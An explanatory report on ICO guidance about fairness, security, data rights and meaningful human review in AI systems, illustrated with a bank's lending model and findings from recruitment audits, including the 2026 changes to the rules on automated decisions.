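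The remedy for an unfair model depends on the cause. If few women applied for loans in the past, a bank's model will mostly learn what predicts repayment among men. It may then underrate women, even if the women in the records repaid more reliably than the men. More data about women could make the model both fairer and more accurate. But if the bank's staff used to refuse women out of prejudice, more records of those decisions would only reinforce the same bias in the model. The bank would have to correct the data, change how the model learns or adjust the finished model.

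### Fairness from design to retirement

Annex A divides the life of a system into eight stages, although the ICO expects developers to move back and forth between them.

| Stage | Main fairness task for the bank |
|---|---|
| 1. Project initiation and design | Define what the model should predict and what decisions it will support |
| 2. Before using personal data | Choose a fairness measure and record why |
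| 3. Data collection | Find out whom the records leave out and how suppliers gathered theirs |
| 4. Analysis and pre-processing | Look for imbalances and correct the training data |
| 5. Model development | Check for proxies and weigh fairness against error rates |
| 6. Model evaluation | Compare results for groups and subgroups |
| 7. Deployment and monitoring | Watch for drift, and log staff overrides and complaints of unfairness |
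| 8. Decommissioning | Plan a replacement, and erase or anonymise personal data |

The design stage matters most, because later testing can't fix a badly defined problem. Nobody can observe creditworthiness directly, so a bank must use a substitute such as past repayment. A customer who missed payments while in hospital may then look the same as one who borrowed recklessly. A model that can only approve or refuse also rules out a smaller loan or different terms. The ICO recommends consulting independent experts and people with experience of the problem, who may notice assumptions that developers miss.

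The data a bank uses to train a lending model can be biased in several ways. Sampling bias arises when the records don't represent the people who will apply for loans, and measurement bias when the bank records something less accurately for one group than for another. Aggregation bias comes from treating different groups as one, such as labelling Catholic, Protestant and Orthodox believers simply as "Christian". Societal bias reflects inequalities that existed before anyone collected the data. Once the model is running, its own decisions can add bias, because retraining it on the loans it approved teaches it little about the people it tends to refuse.

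The ICO suggests checking whether each customer detail acts as a proxy for a protected characteristic. In its example, a bank's model links correct use of capital letters in applications to creditworthiness, so it may penalise applicants with dyslexia. The bank could remove or adjust the data on capitalisation.

Developers can reduce bias before, during or after training. Before training, they can add records from under-represented groups, remove suspect examples or give some records more weight. During training, they can include a fairness measure in what the model optimises, although a model that looks fair on its training data may not stay fair with new applicants. After training, they can adjust the model or combine the outputs of several models, which suits a bank that bought its model and has no access to the training data. None of these techniques guarantees compliance with the Equality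 Act, and the ICO warns that some may conflict with it. For example, a lower pass mark for women could prompt a discrimination claim from men.

The bank then has to evaluate the results by subgroup. In the original illustration, the model is correct for 81.5% of all applicants, but for 88% of group A and only 75% of group B. Separate tests by sex and by ethnic origin could still miss poor results for black women, though figures for smaller subgroups are less certain. The bank also can't settle every complaint with group figures, because the ICO says that a system which treats most people fairly but one person unfairly still infringes the fairness principle.

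Before relying on the new model, the bank should consider running it alongside the old process and investigating any large differences in approvals between groups. The ICO also advises setting limits beyond which the bank will stop using the model. Senior managers should approve the approach, so they need to understand its trade-offs themselves.

### Using sensitive data to test for bias

To compare groups, the bank needs to know who belongs to each. Age and sex are protected characteristics under the Equality Act but are not special category data, so the bank can test for bias by age or sex without meeting an extra condition. Ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation are both protected characteristics and special category data. Disability and pregnancy can also count as special category data because they may reveal information about health.

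None of the Article 9 conditions for using special category data is specifically about testing AI for bias, but the ICO discusses several that might fit:

- **Explicit consent.** The bank asks people to volunteer the information for this purpose.
- **Equality of opportunity.** This is one of the "substantial public interest" conditions in Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018. In the ICO's example, an employer collects the religious beliefs of a sample of applicants to check whether its CV-scoring system disadvantages any group.
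- **Research and statistics.** A university researcher might use this condition to test whether facial recognition works equally well for people of different ethnic origins.

The equality condition seems to fit the bank best, though the bank would almost certainly also need a policy document explaining how it complies. The condition covers monitoring whether groups receive equal treatment, but not using data to make decisions about a particular person. The bank could rely on it to check whether the model underrates applicants from an ethnic minority, but not to feed each new applicant's ethnic origin into the model, even to correct that bias. The ICO does not regard retraining a model on more diverse data as a decision about a particular person.

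This limits the choice of technique, because some methods need the sensitive data only during training and others need it for every live decision. Using it live can help the people concerned. In the ICO's example, a recruitment system uses information about an applicant's disability to allow for its effect on other parts of the application. An employer that does this needs explicit consent or a different public interest condition.

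The new rules for solely automated decisions with significant effects are in Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, such decisions can use special category data if the person gives explicit consent, if the decision is necessary for a contract with them, or if the law requires or authorises it. The last two routes also need a substantial public interest condition. The rules on testing have changed less. In July 2026 the ICO's *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, the web version of the chapter, still gave the same conditions and examples as the 2023 PDF.

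### What auditors found in recruitment tools

The best evidence of how companies handle these problems comes from recruitment. Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited several suppliers of AI tools that find, screen or assess job candidates. Its auditors read policies and design documents, interviewed staff and examined evidence of how the tools worked. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes, on subjects including security and contracts. The companies accepted 97% of the recommendations in full and the rest in part. All had agreed to be audited, so they may well have been more careful than the average supplier. The audits did not cover generative AI or tools that detect emotions in video interviews.

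Most suppliers tested accuracy and bias and could show they had acted on the results. One had not formally tested accuracy before launch and relied on its tool being "at least better than random". The ICO was fairly lenient because the tool gave only indicative grades to recruiters, who could correct them. The ICO said this standard would not usually be enough for a tool that made decisions without human involvement.

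Many suppliers used the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from American employment practice that requires every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The loan example shows that improving a model can make it fail this test. Before the improvement, the approval rate is 65% for group B and 76% for group A, a ratio of 86%, so the model passes. After the bank halves its wrongful approvals in group B, the ratio falls to 72% and the model fails, although it now makes fewer mistakes and satisfies equalised odds. The rule is useful for finding differences that need an explanation, but it doesn't identify their causes.

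Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Several suppliers guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, and used the guesses to check for bias. The ICO objected that suppliers did not always treat a guess about ethnicity as special category data or identify a condition for using it, and that candidates often did not know the guessing took place. The guesses were also too crude to be reliable. They worked only for broad groups such as "white", "black" and "Asian", and suppliers couldn't infer most other protected characteristics at all, so a biased tool could pass its supplier's bias test. The ICO told these suppliers to collect accurate information from candidates instead. One company already did so through an optional survey after its assessment games, and used the profiles of people who didn't answer as a further check.

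In its news release, the ICO (2024) said it had followed up with the companies and confirmed that they had implemented its recommendations. The audit report says only that auditors returned to certain organisations with significant outstanding problems and confirmed that these had "undertaken work towards" implementation. The ICO published a further report on recruitment in 2026, and SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* says that the ICO now expects employers to test regularly for biased outputs and suggests that they consider monthly reviews.

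## Securing the system, answering requests and reviewing automated decisions

Once the bank puts its model into use, it has to protect the model as well as its database. The model can reveal information about the people whose records it was trained on, even to someone who has never seen those records.

### How a model can reveal personal data

The ICO concentrates on two kinds of attack. In a model inversion attack, the attacker knows something about a person in the training data and uses the model's outputs to work out more. In the ICO's first example, a medical model predicts the right dose of an anticoagulant from patients' details. An attacker who knew some demographic facts about a patient could use the model to infer their genetic markers. Fredrikson and colleagues (2015) attacked a facial recognition system that returned a name and a confidence score for each image. An attacker could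 reconstruct the faces of people in the training data by submitting many random faces and watching the scores. The reconstructed faces were imperfect, but human reviewers matched them to the right people with 95% accuracy.

Membership inference shows only whether someone's data was used to train a model. A model tends to make unusually confident predictions about people in its training data, so a very confident prediction is a clue. The harm depends on what membership reveals. It reveals little if the model was trained on a bank's millions of borrowers, but it could expose something people have kept private if the model was trained on a hospital's HIV patients or on customers of a lender that serves only people with serious debts.

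Some models contain training records by design. A support vector machine keeps a few examples to help tell categories apart, and a k-nearest neighbours model compares each new case with stored ones. If the bank sold such a model to another lender, it would also hand over some customers' data, which the ICO tells organisations to treat as a transfer of personal data.

These studies are now dated, and none involved a large language model. Language models carry a more direct risk because they can memorise passages of their training text and repeat them to a user. For a bank that uses a language model, the ICO's general advice to keep up with research on attacks is more useful than its examples.

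### Protecting the data and the model

Developers copy training data between many systems, so the ICO advises them to record every movement and to delete temporary files, such as compressed copies, as soon as they can. Without this audit trail, a bank, for example, may not know where its customers' records are.

The bank also has to check software that it didn't write. The ICO cites research that found popular machine learning frameworks contained up to 887,000 lines of code and relied on as many as 137 other pieces of software. In January 2019 a vulnerability became known in NumPy, a widely used programming library. It could let an attacker run malicious code disguised as training data. The ICO recommends subscribing to security alerts, reviewing source code and keeping the development environment separate from other systems where possible.

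Models are easier to attack if they are overfitted, meaning they have learned the details of particular records instead of general patterns. Overfitting can happen when developers use too many details about each customer or too few customers. Avoiding overfitting also improves predictions about new applicants, though a model that isn't overfitted can still leak data.

If brokers can query the bank's model online, the bank can look for suspicious patterns, limit the number of queries and suspend accounts. The bank loses most of this oversight if it gives a partner the whole model, but it is still responsible for assessing whether the partner's use could expose customers' data.

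The bank could also withhold confidence scores, since attackers can exploit them. But the ICO suggests elsewhere in the guidance that telling rejected loan applicants how reliable a prediction was could help them challenge it. The bank might explain the uncertainty to each applicant without returning precise scores to everyone who can query the model.

### Requests about training data

People can ask to see their personal data, or to have it corrected or erased. In some circumstances they can also object to its use or take a copy elsewhere (data portability). These rights can apply to the training data, the model's outputs and the model itself.

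Developers usually strip names and contact details from training data and convert the rest into a form that suits the model. The ICO says the result may still be personal data if the bank can single someone out. For example, a past customer might supply the dates and amounts of their loans, which could be enough to find their record. The bank must then take reasonable steps to check who they are and respond to their request. If it can show that it can't identify the person, most of these rights don't apply unless the person provides more information. The bank can't dismiss a request as excessive just because AI makes it harder to answer.

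The bank can't ignore a request to correct a wrong income figure in one training record just because the error will hardly affect the model. If the bank can train its model just as well without that customer's record, it is also unlikely to have a good reason to refuse a request to erase the record from the training set.

Erasing a person's record from the training data does not normally require deleting the model. The model has learned patterns from many thousands of people's records. The ICO requires deletion or retraining only if the model contains the person's data or someone could infer the data from it.

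The bank's lawful basis affects which other rights apply. The right to data portability covers data that people provided under consent or a contract, so it would not apply if the bank trained its model on the basis of legitimate interests, but people could object to that use.

### Requests about scores and the model itself

An applicant who thinks a bank's risk score is wrong will find it hard to have the score rectified, because the ICO does not consider a score inaccurate if it is recorded as an estimate. The applicant can ask the bank to correct a wrong income figure used to calculate the score, but otherwise it makes more sense to challenge the decision. The right to data portability doesn't cover scores either, because the applicant did not provide them.

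If the model contains training records by design, the bank can usually show a person their record without changing the model. Correcting or erasing the record may mean retraining or deleting the model. Good records of each version of the model make retraining cheaper, though the law doesn't require them.

Accidental leaks are harder to deal with. The ICO accepts that the bank may be unable to tell whether someone could infer a person's data from the model unless that person presents evidence. This puts customers in a weak position, since few could test a bank's model. The ICO partly makes up for this by advising organisations to check regularly for such leaks.

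### When human review counts

Data protection law has special rules for solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. A bank might avoid these rules by having a loan officer make the final decision, but only if the officer's review is meaningful. The ICO warns that a decision still falls under the rules if someone has merely "rubber-stamped" it.

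A reviewer must actively check the model's recommendation, weigh it against other factors and have the authority and competence to reject it. Someone who only types an applicant's details into the system is not reviewing the decision. The review may also not be enough if the reviewer sees only the data that the model used. The reviewer might need to phone the applicant, who could explain, for example, that they missed payments while in hospital.

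Review can fail even when the reviewer has all the necessary powers. Reviewers may trust a computer's output and stop questioning it, which is known as automation bias, or they may be unable to judge the output because the model is too hard to interpret. The ICO suggests checking whether reviewers can predict how different inputs would change the result, identify the inputs that mattered most and recognise when the result might be wrong.

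The LIME tool can help by using a simpler model to approximate how the real one behaves in cases similar to the one under review. It might show that a short employment history contributed most to a refusal. But it does not reproduce the real model's logic and can mislead reviewers.

The ICO wants organisations to design for human review from the start and not rely on training alone. Training should tell officers how often the model is wrong and what they are expected to add. Officers also need to be confident that they can overrule the model without penalty, which is hard to achieve if managers treat every disagreement as a delay.

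### An officer who almost always agrees

The ICO tells organisations to analyse how often reviewers accept or reject an AI system's output, and why. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed the cases, the decisions may count as solely automated. The ICO sets no numerical threshold for meaningful review, so if a loan officer reviews every refusal a model proposes and confirms 98% of them, that rate alone doesn't determine whether the review was meaningful.

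A high rate of agreement is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer is careless. In the invented lending figures used earlier to illustrate accuracy, the model refused 590 applicants, of whom 130, or 22%, would have repaid. An officer who confirmed 98% of those refusals would overturn only about 12. Many of the refusals the officer confirmed may have looked right on the evidence available.

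An auditor would need to know how long the officer spends on each file, what they look at besides the score and what reasons they record. The bank could also put files with known mistakes into the queue and count how many the officer catches. If the review is a formality, the bank must either make it meaningful or follow the rules for solely automated decisions.

### From Article 22 to Articles 22A to 22D

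The 2023 edition explains the rules on solely automated decisions as they stood in Article 22 of the UK GDPR. People had a right not to be subject to such decisions if the effects were legal or similarly significant, apart from a few exceptions (Fieldfisher, *Article 22 GDPR*). Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox notes that the change is not retroactive, so the old rules still govern a loan refused in January 2026.

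The new law defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, such as credit scoring. The table compares the rules for an automated loan refusal.

| | Old Article 22 | Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| No special category data | The decision had to be necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent | The bank can use any lawful basis that fits, except recognised legitimate interest |
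| Some special category data | The bank also needed explicit consent to use that data, or a substantial public interest condition | The bank needs explicit consent, or a substantial public interest condition together with contractual necessity or legal authority |
| Applicant's safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to give their view and a right to contest the decision; the ICO also listed an explanation | Information about the decision, human intervention, a chance to make representations and a right to contest the decision |

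For ordinary data, the bank no longer has to fit the refusals into one of the old exceptions if its officer's review proves to be a formality. But the law still requires it to tell applicants about the decisions and offer a way to challenge them.

The rules on automated decision-making (ADM) remain strict for special category data. The ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026) says they apply even if an organisation uses only a small amount of this data. For example, the account transactions a bank feeds into its model might include payments to a trade union or a clinic. Explicit consent may also be harder to rely on than it looks, because Article 22B requires the decision to be based "entirely" on data whose use the person has explicitly agreed to. On that wording, the person would have to agree to the use of the ordinary data as well.

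With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations that set out what counts as meaningful human involvement or a similarly significant effect, and that add detail to the safeguards. While the bill was before Parliament, critics objected to letting ministers redefine such central concepts. They also argued that the bill removed an existing right from everyone subject to a decision that did not involve special category data.

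### The draft guidance of March 2026

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of the draft guidance on the new rules, lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a significant decision. It is also more specific about what counts as human review. A suitably trained person with the power to change the result should consider every case, and must do so before the bank applies the decision. Spot checks are not enough, because some applicants would get no review.

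The draft distinguishes this involvement from the human intervention that people can request after a solely automated decision. A bank that automates all its refusals needs to review a refusal only if the applicant asks, but each review must be able to change the result. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the bank must respond within a month, or three months if the request is complex or the person has made several requests.

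Applicants also need an explanation of their own refusal, and repeating the privacy notice isn't enough. The ICO suggests that someone refused a loan might need to know what data the system used, what period the data covered and which risk factors it identified. This is much more specific than the 2023 edition's "explanation about the logic of the decision".

The ICO is less convincing on when automation is necessary, which most lawful bases require. *How do we carry out ADM lawfully?* (2026) says that efficiency and consistency are not enough on their own. Yet in its example of legitimate interests, an employer justifies automated shortlisting by the volume of applications, the time saved and greater consistency. A bank could make the same argument about loans, and the draft does not make clear what more the bank would need to show.

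The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), compares four options, ranging from minimal changes to a more ambitious update. The most ambitious option would have set out different degrees of human involvement and specified which were meaningful. A bank whose officer agrees too readily with the system's decisions would want that detail. The ICO judged this option too hard to deliver and chose a simpler update.

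The ICO estimated that reading the guidance would cost each organisation £111 and that about 44,000 businesses use automated decisions, which implies a total cost of roughly £4.9 million. It expects the benefits to outweigh the costs but puts a monetary value on few of them. It lists a £4.7 million annual saving in legal costs, taken from the government's assessment of the Act, but says in a footnote that this saving results from the legislation and not from the guidance.

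Lawyers cautiously welcomed the draft. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026) called it "a useful steer" but warned that it could change, while Slaughter and May saw some relaxations but "no free pass". The critics' main objection was to the Act itself, so the guidance could not resolve it.

Edwin Coe expected in *AI and recruitment* that a final version would appear later in 2026, but it was still forthcoming in mid-November. The ICO had said in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that it would keep the previous version available until it finalised the new one.

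### What the ICO found in recruitment

The best evidence that human review often falls short comes from employers. The ICO spoke to more than 30 of them between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*, published alongside the draft. They took part voluntarily, and the ICO stresses that this was not an audit or investigation. The sample can't show how common the problem is nationally, though employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator are unlikely to be the most careless.

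Most of the employers thought their tools only supported human decisions. But in *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its report, the ICO says the evidence indicated that employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. The report's summary is more cautious and says many employers were "likely" relying on such decisions. Many tools give candidates a "fit" score, which is a form of profiling. An employer who applies the result without considering whether it is appropriate is not meaningfully involved.

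These employers probably owed candidates safeguards they were not providing. The ICO told them to be more open about automation and to apply human review consistently to everyone at the same stage of hiring, rather than reviewing some candidates properly and deciding on the rest by score alone.

The Better Hiring Institute, which campaigns for faster and fairer recruitment, welcomed the report in the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026). DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) told employers to treat the report as a strong signal that enforcement might follow.

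The findings also cast doubt on the figure of 44,000 businesses in the ICO's impact assessment. That figure relies on a 2024 survey in which 1% of businesses reported using automated decision-making. The ICO suggests that the share is low because many organisations keep a human involved, but its recruitment report shows that they can easily be wrong about this. The assessment also cites Bank of England research which found that only 2% of automated decision-making uses in finance were fully autonomous, but for the same reason, a bank can't assume that human review in the rest is meaningful.
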